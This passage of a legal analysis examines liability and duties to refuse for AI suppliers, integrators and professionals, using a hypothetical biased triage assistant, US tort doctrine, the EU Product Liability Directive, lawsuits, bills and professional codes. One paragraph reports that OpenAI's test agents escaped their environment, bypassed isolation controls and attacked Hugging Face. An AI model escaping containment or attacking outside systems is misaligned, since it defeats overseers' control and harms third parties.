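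Suppose the hospital network uses the triage assistant, which tells a patient from the badly served group to wait, and she has a heart attack in the waiting room. Her lawyers could propose an alternative design that sends everyone in that group straight to a nurse. Disclosing the group's higher miss rate in the manual would probably not protect the integrator, because the Restatement's commentary says a warning does not replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. The integrator would then have to improve the assistant but could keep selling it.

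In rare cases, the Restatement treats a product as so dangerous and of so little use that its design is defective even if no safer version exists. One example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure. Defective design is even harder to prove for prescription drugs and devices, because well-informed clinicians must be unwilling to prescribe the product to any class of patients. Few courts have adopted that test, and it would not cover a triage assistant, because nobody prescribes one. But under such a rule, a product that fails one group can avoid being found defective because it helps another.

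Negligence law can require a company to withhold a system if no lesser precaution is enough. Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of injury without it and L is the size of the loss.

To apply the formula to the triage case, suppose the network sees 10,000 emergencies a year, 1,000 of them in the badly served group. Suppose also that nurses working alone would miss 2% of emergencies in every group. The assistant misses 20% in the badly served group, or 180 more than the nurses would. If one in 30 of those led to an injury costing $1 million, the expected loss would be 180 × 1/30 × $1 million = $6 million a year. Leaving that group to the nurses might cost $1 million a year, so using the assistant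 for that group would be negligent.

The result changes if the network can't reliably tell who belongs to the group, because the only precaution left is not to use the assistant at all. If the assistant prevents $10 million of harm to other patients, the burden of refusing to use it exceeds the expected loss, and Hand's formula allows the network to deploy it despite a known danger to one group. However, jurors need not reason this way, and discrimination law may forbid the deployment.

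AI makers are more likely to face negligence claims than strict liability, according to the law professor Ryan Calo. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), he predicts that courts applying current law will seldom impose strict liability if they consider AI socially useful. Injured people would then have to prove carelessness while the industry has few settled standards of care. Another law professor, Anat Lior, says they may be able to prove it without examining the model's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. It is harder to infer fault from a triage error, because careful nurses also miss emergencies.

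### Suppliers of components

A general-purpose model inside a triage assistant is legally similar to a valve inside a boiler. Under Section 5 of the Restatement, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration makes that product defective. Otherwise, the supplier of a sound component does not have to check what its customer builds. The reason given in the commentary is that such a duty would require suppliers to become expert enough to review the decisions of companies that are already responsible for the finished product.

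A provider that sells access to its model over the internet, through an API, will usually be liable only for defects in the model itself. If the assistant ranks patients badly because the integrator gave the model too little information, the integrator is responsible. If the model garbles drug names in any medical setting, the patient has a better claim against the provider. Many cases will be harder to classify because a general-purpose model has no single use for a court to judge it by. For example, being bad at triage doesn't necessarily make a model defective if it drafts letters well.

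The provider is more likely to be liable when its own engineers work on the customer's system. Under the commentary, substantial participation can include helping to redesign the product to fit the component, or playing a large role in choosing the component. Technical advice about the component does not count by itself, so explaining how to format requests probably wouldn't change the provider's liability. If the provider's engineers choose the model, write its triage instructions and set the score below which patients wait, the provider would probably be liable for a defect in the finished design.

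Section 5 gives the provider a reason to withhold its help from a design it thinks unsafe, though it does not require that team to withdraw. It also gives the provider a reason to keep its engineers away from customers, even though they would learn about problems like the triage assistant's missed emergencies by working with them.

A consultant that only recommends the assistant sells no product or component, so a patient would have to sue it for negligent advice and show that it owed a duty to her as well as to its client.

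### Who has to receive a warning

Several defences excuse a supplier from warning the person at risk. Under the sophisticated-user defence, a supplier need not warn people who already know of a danger or should know of it because of their trade. A related rule covers sophisticated intermediaries. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can leave warnings to a knowledgeable buyer only if it actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to pass them on. A model provider could make this argument about an experienced medical integrator, but it would struggle if it knew that the integrator removed the warnings from its manuals.

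Under the learned-intermediary rule, a drug maker normally satisfies its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who weighs the risks for each patient. The triage integrator might argue that a warning to the network's clinicians is enough for the same reason. That argument works only if the clinicians can use the warning. A nurse who sees a ranking, but not the reasons for it or the miss rate for that patient's group, has little basis for weighing the risk to that patient.

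The US Supreme Court considered the reverse situation, in which the danger comes from a part that someone else adds, in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had sold the Navy pumps, turbines and blowers that needed asbestos parts or insulation to work. They often delivered the equipment without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two sailors developed cancer and died, and their families sued the manufacturers. The court held that a manufacturer must warn if:

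- its product requires the incorporation of a part;
- it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses; and
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product can "require" a part if the manufacturer tells buyers to add it or the product would be useless without it. The court rejected the broader rule that a manufacturer must warn whenever it can foresee a dangerous addition, partly because manufacturers would then issue too many warnings. The decision binds courts only in maritime cases, though courts can adopt its reasoning in other cases.

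An integrator that sells triage software and tells the hospital to connect a particular company's model to it would resemble the pump makers. If the integrator knows that the combination misses emergencies, it cannot avoid the duty to warn just because it didn't supply the model. The test fits the model provider less well, since a model does not require a triage product to work. Even when all three parts of the test are met, the manufacturer only has to warn, so the pump makers could have kept selling pumps.

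### After the sale

Section 10 of the Restatement sometimes requires a seller to warn about a danger it discovers after the sale. The risk must be serious enough to justify the burden of warning, and the seller must be able to identify people who are unlikely to know of the danger and can act on a warning. Under section 11, a seller must recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires it, but a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must conduct it carefully. Without such an order, an integrator that learns of missed emergencies could satisfy these post-sale rules by writing to the hospital.

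Those rules suit products that the seller no longer controls. A company that sold a faulty press ten years ago has to find the press before fixing it, but a model provider can change or switch off a hosted model within hours. A patient could argue that the provider distributes the model again each time it answers a request, and so must meet the design and negligence rules each time. If courts accepted this argument, a weak duty to recall would become something close to a duty to suspend. The argument is plausible, but no settled American rule supports it.

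### Negligent entrustment

The clearest tort duty to refuse comes from negligent entrustment. A supplier can be liable for giving something to a person it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk driver. Warning the driver would not excuse the lender, who had a duty to refuse the loan.

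Some courts apply negligent entrustment to sales. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother had telephoned a gun shop, explained that her daughter was severely mentally ill and asked the shop not to sell her daughter a gun. The shop sold her daughter one anyway, and within hours the daughter used it to kill her father. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed the mother's claim to proceed.

Section 389 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers a supplier who knows, or has reason to know, that an object is unlikely to be made reasonably safe before its expected use. The supplier can be liable to people the object endangers, even after warning the recipient. If courts applied this rule to software, an integrator that knew the hospital would switch on the assistant before it was fixed could not protect itself by disclosing the pilot result.

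In the Restatement, both rules concern physical objects and physical injury, so a rejected job applicant could not easily use them. They also depend on what the supplier knew about the recipient or the expected use, and a model provider with thousands of API customers will seldom know enough. The provider would be in the gun shop's position if a nurse at the hospital wrote to it about the missed emergencies and the provider kept supplying the model for triage.

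The two kinds of model provider compare as follows:

| Doctrine | Most it usually demands | Provider that only sells by API | Provider whose engineers help build the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | A safer design; in rare cases, no sale | Exposed for faults in the model | Exposed for the finished system as well, if its role was substantial |
| Sophisticated intermediary | A warning to someone able to pass it on | Can often rely on a competent integrator | Harder to rely on others, because its staff can see whether anyone heeds the warning |
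| *DeVries* | A warning about a required part | Usually outside the test | Within it if the provider sells a product that needs another company's dangerous part |
| Post-sale duties | A warning; no general duty to recall | Can reach account holders, but perhaps not the hospital | Can tell the hospital directly |
| Negligent entrustment | Refusal to supply | Seldom knows enough | Much more likely to know |

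### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, so selling a model through an API does not exempt it. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

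A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it. They must also consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on the market, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The claimant does not need to prove carelessness. The directive's preamble adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. An integrator therefore has to fix a dangerous assistant, keep it off the market or pay for the injuries it causes.

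The integrator is liable as the manufacturer of the finished assistant. The model provider is liable too if its model is a defective component that made the assistant defective, and the patient can claim the full amount from either of them. The provider has a defence if the defect is due to the integrator's design or instructions, much as under section 5 of the American Restatement. The directive has no separate test of substantial participation. But a provider whose engineers wrote the triage instructions would have trouble blaming them on the integrator, and might count as a manufacturer of the assistant if the two companies developed it jointly.

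Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software they still control, or from the lack of a safety update they could have supplied. If the provider's update made the triage assistant unsafe the week after the pilot, the provider could not defend itself by arguing that the original version was safe.

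A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and sells it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. A hospital that develops a system for its own use also becomes one, but a hospital that only uses someone else's product does not. In the *Dutrueux* case (2011), about a boy burned by a heated mattress during surgery, the EU's Court of Justice held that the old directive did not cover a hospital using defective equipment to treat a patient. National law could still make the hospital pay, as French law did. The same division should apply to a buyer of the triage assistant.

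Patients have long had difficulty proving what went wrong inside a complicated product. Under the new directive, a court must presume a defect in any of these situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
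- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect, the link or both are likely. The postponement of the AI Act weakens the presumption about safety requirements, because a patient cannot rely on a breach of the act's high-risk requirements for triage systems until they apply in December 2027.

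Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. If a biased system refuses someone a loan, that person has no claim under the directive, so it gives the lender little reason to hold the system back.

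EU countries must write the directive into national law by the same date, 9 December. A patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline she would have to rely on the old national law, which courts would interpret as far as possible in line with the new rules. She might also sue the state for its delay. A delay could last for years. France was supposed to adopt the 1985 directive by 1988 but did not do so until 1998.

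In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases that product liability leaves out. It would have helped people who sue over someone's fault, including a buyer's, by giving them access to evidence and a presumption of causation in some cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, but the dispute over AI liability has since revived. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba calls the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a new act that covers testing and development as well as finished products. The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replies that the AI Act is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, takes a similar view, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

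Van Sparrentak has identified a real gap, because the new product directive exempts a company that never put the product on the market. But the directive doesn't cover most buyers either, and a new law about testing would not help a patient sue the hospital. The 2022 proposal would have made her case easier to prove.

### What courts have done

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son took his own life. She also sued Google, alleging that its models and engineers helped create the app. In May 2025 the federal trial judge let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker that had substantially participated in integrating its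 models into the app.

Reason (2025) expected the case to help clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care, but in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The judge had been willing to apply section 5 to a model provider closely involved in the finished product, but did not decide whether Google had done what the mother alleged. The ruling is weak precedent against a provider that only sells by API.

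*Mobley v. Workday* is a lawsuit against a software supplier under employment law. Derek Mobley says that more than 100 employers rejected him after using Workday's software to screen applicants, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him pursue his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, reasoning that employers had delegated part of their traditional role in rejecting applicants to the software. In May 2025 the court let the age claims proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

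Mobley's theory fits integrators whose products make recommendations or decisions, and it covers losses that the EU directive leaves out. If the theory succeeds, a vendor could be directly liable for supplying a screening tool it knows is discriminatory, even if the employer is also at fault.

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to look for a dropped phone while his foot was on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury found a design defect and a failure to warn, and assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.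 Tesla had said it would appeal.

The design argument in that case was close to a duty to refuse. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access motorways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere, when it could have designed the software not to engage on unsuitable roads. An integrator could similarly build a triage assistant that does not rank patients for whom it is unreliable. The jury also held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver was plainly careless, so a supplier cannot assume that a buyer's or user's mistake will free it from liability.

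Other decisions hold the organisation that offers a system to the public responsible for what the system tells people. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes two examples. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument. In June 2026, a German court ruled that Google was liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier argues that a business should answer for its AI as it would for its staff. The Canadian decision binds no other court and involved a few hundred dollars, but its reasoning would also apply to a hospital that blamed its triage assistant.

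In the newest of the four main cases, *People v. OpenAI Foundation*, California seeks an injunction, among other remedies. The state sued on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports, and says it is strengthening its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

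California did not plead product liability, which would have fitted badly because OpenAI was testing the models and Hugging Face was neither a buyer nor a user of them. The state relies instead on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The remedies include penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and, more importantly, court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the danger. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI develops and tests its models before anyone else is harmed.

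Public nuisance claims have succeeded against manufacturers in California. In 2017 an appeals court upheld much of a judgment against former makers of lead paint who had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. It is unclear whether the theory extends to the testing of AI agents.

### The American debate over lawsuits and rules

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration promoted liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is for "the creators" to be "liable for what they build", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which the president called "morally binding".

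The argument for liability is that companies know their own systems better than regulators do and will take care if they must pay for the damage. That depends on courts making them pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful developers must be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to get when an agent acts on its own. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned in an interview with Bloomberg that nobody might be held responsible under current law when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for.

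Paul Ohm was more optimistic about existing civil law when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He argued that judges can adapt old tort principles to new situations and that federal consumer-protection law could help, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Even if courts do adapt, they will do so case by case, after people have been injured, and a hospital deciding this month whether to use an AI assistant cannot wait for their rulings.

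Several bills would make the answer clearer:

| Proposal | When a maker would be liable | When a user would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley, 2025) | Careless design or warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product | It substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it; it may also stand in for a maker that cannot pay or is beyond the court's reach |
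| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy, 2026) | It fails to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack | It knows that its agent will recklessly cause hacking damage |
| CLAIM Act (draft by Representative Trahan, 2026) | Its agent causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | The published summaries concentrate on developers |

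*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the Hawley–Murphy bill, which would add both criminal and civil liability. A developer could break the law through carelessness, but a user would have to know about the danger. A business that didn't test its agent would therefore be safer from liability than one that did, which gives buyers the wrong incentive. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's draft is meant to help third parties sue. The draft would suit a victim like Hugging Face, which had no dealings with the system that harmed it.

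The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has the widest scope. It would define AI systems as products, settling a question the judge in *Garcia* had to work through. It counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not avoid responsibility for a capability just because it had not planned it. A developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, however much care it took, and could not use a contract with the buyer to waive rights or unreasonably limit its liability for the harm.

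The bill would do much less to make a buyer refuse. If the hospital network used the triage assistant as the integrator intended, it would not be modifying or misusing the assistant, even if the network had seen the pilot result. A court would normally have to dismiss the network from a case under the bill as long as the integrator was in court and able to pay. The patient could still try a negligence claim under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict. But the bill concentrates federal liability on the developer, even though the network can most easily stop the assistant in its own wards.

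None of these three bills requires anyone to approve a system before deployment. Two other ideas in the Senate would let the government act before anyone is injured. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In 2025, Hawley, who sponsors two of the liability bills, and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a separate bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment.

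## Which professionals must refuse unsafe work, and could the same duty bind those who build or recommend AI?

Some professionals must refuse unsafe or illegal work before it hurts anyone, even if the client wants to go ahead. A structural engineer must not approve plans that break the building code, and an American pharmacist must not fill an opioid prescription that has no medical purpose. No equivalent rule covers most of the people who build systems like the triage assistant, or the consultants who recommend them.

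These duties are stronger than a contract, which binds only the parties that signed it and can be changed if they agree. If the hospital network asks for the assistant despite the pilot results, the integrator's contract will usually require it to deliver. A licensed professional also owes duties to outsiders, such as the people who will cross a bridge, and the client cannot waive those duties. A licensing board can end the career of someone who breaks them, even if the employer was satisfied. For some work, the law also requires the professional's signature. American cities generally won't permit a large building without an engineer's sealed drawings, so an engineer can delay the project by withholding the seal.

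The licence makes a refusal harder to get around, which was one of Kraakman's conditions for a useful gatekeeper. A client whose engineer refuses can look for another, but the next engineer owes the same duty and could also lose their licence. Many ordinary workers also have a right to stop dangerous work, but that right mostly protects the workers themselves.

### Engineers and the seal

The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Membership in the society is voluntary, but state licensing boards enforce similar rules.

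The code most clearly requires engineers to refuse when plans do not conform to engineering standards. An engineer may not complete, sign or seal such plans. If the client insists, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

A different rule applies when someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, as when managers overruled the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineer must then notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority, but need not withdraw. This rule would probably apply to an engineer at the triage integrator, because no engineering standard sets a maximum miss rate for triage software. She would have to report the missed emergencies but could keep working on the assistant.

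### The Hyatt Regency collapse

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Missouri's licensing board brought a case against the structural engineers. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Judge Smith (1988) described what the engineers had left to others.

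The engineering firm G.C.E. had agreed to provide all the structural engineering for the hotel. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his seal on the structural drawings, which made him the engineer of record. His employee Daniel Duncan ran the project. A separate company, Havens Steel, made the steelwork.

The two walkways hung from the atrium ceiling, one directly above the other. In the original design, each steel rod ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway and down to the lower one, so the upper walkway did not have to support the lower. Havens had trouble making this design and proposed two sets of rods, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower. If each walkway put a load W on a rod, the connection at the upper walkway now had to carry 2W instead of W. Federal investigators later found that the connection in the first design had 60% of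 the strength the building code required, and the connection as built had 31%.

Duncan approved the change without making the necessary calculations and assured the architect that it was safe. When a technician at G.C.E. asked about it, he replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept".

Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections. Engineers often left such work to steel companies, and Havens employed engineers who could do it. But Duncan's drawings made the connections look finished and left out the loads Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed G.C.E. had designed them. Gillum sealed the relevant drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had.

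The engineers had another chance to find the fault. After poor workmanship caused the atrium roof to collapse during construction, the owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection himself. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

Gillum argued that he couldn't accept responsibility for the steel company's drawings because he had no authority over its staff. The court rejected this defence because, under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any plan became responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement that specified which documents he was vouching for and disclaimed the rest. Gillum had attached no such statement. The court held that he could not delegate this responsibility and that industry custom could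 not override the statute. The law's purpose was to place responsibility on "a known and identified certificated engineer".

Duncan, Gillum and the firm all lost their licences. The appeal court reversed one finding of misconduct, about Gillum's review of the atrium, because the board had not charged him with it. It upheld everything else. It also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, whereas a tort claim usually requires an injury.

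An integrator could make Gillum's argument about a model that another company trained. Under a rule like Missouri's, it would have to either take responsibility for the finished assistant, including the model, or state in writing that it does not vouch for the model. That statement would at least warn the hospital that nobody has checked the model for this use. A personal duty gives people a strong reason to check, but some will still sign without checking. Gillum's seal didn't make him check anything, and the board filed its complaint more than two years after the collapse.

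### Pharmacists and suspicious prescriptions

American pharmacists have a duty to refuse some prescriptions written by other professionals. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 1306.04 Purpose of issue of prescription*, a prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a "legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of practice. The prescriber is responsible for prescribing properly, "but a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". According to the fuller text quoted in a pharmacy-law textbook from Skyscape, anyone who knowingly fills an invalid prescription faces penalties, and so does the person who wrote it.

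Pharmacists look for "red flags", such as a patient who keeps asking for early refills or a dangerous combination of drugs. The Justice Department's *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024), in its lawsuit against the pharmacy chain CVS, explains that pharmacists may not fill such a prescription until they have investigated and resolved the red flags. If they can't, they must refuse to dispense the drug, even without proof that the doctor is corrupt.

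A hospital that receives an AI system it did not train, from a supplier it trusts, is in much the same position as a pharmacist who receives a prescription someone else wrote. A rule like the pharmacist's would prevent the hospital from putting the system into use until somebody had explained the missed emergencies in the pilot, even if the supplier offered assurances.

### What happened when pharmacies wanted speed

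Pharmacists at a large chain decide whether to fill each prescription, but head office sets staffing levels. The Justice Department alleged that CVS set staffing so low and demanded such speed that pharmacists could not do the required checks. One pharmacist described having less than a minute to judge whether a prescription was accurate and safe. According to the complaint, the company rejected a checklist for some high-risk opioids after calculating that it would add $11 million in labour costs. It also barred individual stores from refusing all prescriptions from a doctor, even when its own pharmacists had identified him as running a "pill mill", a practice that hands out prescriptions without medical need.

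If these allegations are true, the pharmacists still had a legal duty to refuse but were much less able to carry it out. No court ruled on the allegations. Durkin Richer (2026) reports in *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* that CVS agreed in October 2026 to pay $315 million and add safeguards, without admitting wrongdoing.

Walgreens, another large chain, settled similar allegations in April 2025 for $300 million, also without any finding of liability. The Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million* describes terms that place duties on the company itself. For seven years, Walgreens must verify that it has enough pharmacy staff to comply with the law, and must maintain a system for blocking prescriptions from doctors it learns are writing illegitimate ones. These terms address the weakness of placing the duty only on pharmacists, who can't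 check prescriptions properly if their employer doesn't give them time.

CVS complained that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice". It also argued that pharmacists face liability whatever they do, because they are accused of dispensing both too many opioids and too few, according to RISE's *Justice Department sues CVS for filling unlawful opioid prescriptions*. The second point is serious because a pharmacist who refuses a genuine prescription leaves a patient in pain, and refusing a useful AI triage tool also means losing its benefits.

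Ohio's opioid litigation shows that a clear duty does not guarantee that anyone can sue over a breach. In 2021 a federal jury found that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had helped to cause a public nuisance in two Ohio counties by oversupplying opioids, and a judge later ordered them to pay about $650 million (Fierce Healthcare, *Federal appeals court axes $650M opioid judgment against CVS, Walmart and Walgreens*). In December 2024 the state's supreme court ruled that the Ohio Product Liability Act had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products (ABA Journal, *Opioid suits can't be based on nuisance law in Ohio*). A federal appeals court then threw out the judgment on 31 January 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *CVS, Walgreens, Walmart Evade $650 Million Ohio Opioid Judgment*, 2025).

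The reversal depended on what kind of claim the counties could bring and did not clear the pharmacies of filling bad prescriptions. The pharmacists' duty comes from federal drug law, which the Ohio ruling did not change.

### Lawyers who report upwards and withdraw

A company's lawyer usually has to raise a problem with someone above the manager before refusing to continue. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023), a model that states can adapt, applies when the lawyer knows that someone in the organisation is breaking the law, or intends to, in a way likely to injure the organisation substantially. The lawyer must normally refer the matter to a higher authority in the organisation, and if necessary to the highest, which is usually the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, the lawyer may, but need not, reveal confidential information as far as necessary to protect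 the organisation from substantial injury.

Lawyers who handle securities matters for public companies have a more detailed procedure. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (2012), a lawyer with credible evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer, who must look into it. If the response is inadequate, the lawyer must take the evidence to the board's audit committee, other independent directors or the full board. A lawyer who believes the company fired them for reporting may tell the board so. The commission also proposed that outside lawyers should resign and notify the commission if the company still did nothing, but it never adopted that part.

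The American Bar Association's Rule 1.16 requires lawyers to decline a client or withdraw if the representation would break the law or professional rules. In 2023 the association added an express duty to inquire into the facts, after criticism that lawyers were missing signs of money laundering. The D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026) concludes that lawyers already had this duty, and lists six states that have adopted similar changes.

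New York's version, in force since 1 July 2026, goes further by requiring lawyers to refuse or withdraw if they know, or reasonably should know, that the work will result in a violation. *The Amendments to Rule 1.16* (Gross, 2026) explains that a lawyer's inquiry can be proportionate to their practice and resources. The rule also protects lawyers who reasonably believed they had inquired enough, even if they were wrong. This protection avoids part of the problem in the Prodigy case, where monitoring added to a company's liability.

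These rules would stop few unsafe AI systems, because they cover only illegal conduct, and the duty to report also depends on harm to the client. If the hospital network's lawyer knew that launching the triage assistant would break discrimination law and expose the network to large claims, she would normally have to raise the matter with more senior people, up to the board if necessary. If the launch was lawful but dangerous, neither rule would require her to act. The association's confidentiality rule would allow but not require her to disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

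The reporting procedure itself would be easy to copy. A company could require its engineers to report serious safety concerns to a named executive, and then to independent directors if the executive didn't respond. This would get the pilot results to someone with the power to stop the launch.

### McKinsey and the limits of liability for advice

Management consultants have no licence to lose, but in December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations into its work for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. In 2013 McKinsey had advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" sales, partly by sending sales representatives to the doctors likely to prescribe the most. Federal prosecutors said these included doctors whose prescriptions were unsafe and medically unnecessary. McKinsey knew that a Purdue company had pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading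 people about the drug's risks.

The government charged McKinsey's American business with conspiring to misbrand a controlled drug, and with obstruction because a senior partner had destroyed records. The government agreed to drop the charges if the firm complied with the settlement for five years. The prosecutor in charge said this was the first time a management consultancy had been held criminally responsible for advice that led to a client's crime.

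The case is a narrow precedent for AI. McKinsey was liable for its advice only because its client committed a crime and the firm knowingly helped. A consultant who sees the missed emergencies and still recommends the triage assistant is probably not helping anyone commit a crime, since careless deployment usually isn't one. To be liable on the same basis, the consultant would have to give advice that furthered something illegal, such as deceiving a regulator about the pilot.

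The settlement also required McKinsey to stop advising on the marketing of controlled drugs and to set up a system for identifying high-risk client work. This is close to a duty to refuse, but it binds only one firm.

Consultants can also be liable for careless advice about computers. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), a company hired the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to help choose a computer system that would need little modification or training, but ended up with an unsuitable one. A federal appeals court upheld a jury's finding of negligence and agreed that the firm had to meet a professional standard of care, partly because its internal guidelines had adopted the accounting profession's standards for consulting. A hospital might bring the same kind of claim against an AI consultant that ignored the pilot results. The case also gives consultancies a reason to avoid adopting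 demanding standards, since doing so makes it easier for clients to prove that they broke them.

### Computing codes without a licence behind them

Computing has had ethics codes for decades, and parts of them are as demanding as the engineers' code. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computing professionals, revised its code in 2018. Under the code, a system whose future risks can't be reliably predicted needs frequent reassessment as people use it, "or it should not be deployed". The code calls for extraordinary care with machine learning in particular. The IEEE, a society for electrical engineers and related professions, asks its members to put public safety first and promptly disclose dangers. An older code that the ACM wrote with the IEEE's computer society tells software engineers to approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is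 safe.

These societies can expel a member but can't stop that person from working, and many AI developers never join. Knowing about the code may not change what people do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas. Telling participants to consider the code had no observable effect on their choices. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the code might still have an effect in a real dispute, where a developer might want a rule to show the boss. But the study provides no evidence that publishing a better code would be enough.

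Courts have been reluctant to recognise malpractice in computing. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to recognise a new tort of "computer malpractice", reasoning that work does not attract greater liability just because it is complex and important to business. In 1992, another federal court there rejected a malpractice claim against computer consultants. It reasoned that clients place special trust in professionals because of their licences and ethical duties, and that computer consultants had no comparable obligations. On that reasoning, malpractice law cannot cover computing until the field has enforceable professional duties. A few courts have disagreed, as in *Diversified Graphics*, but ordinary negligence and contract law still govern most software disputes.

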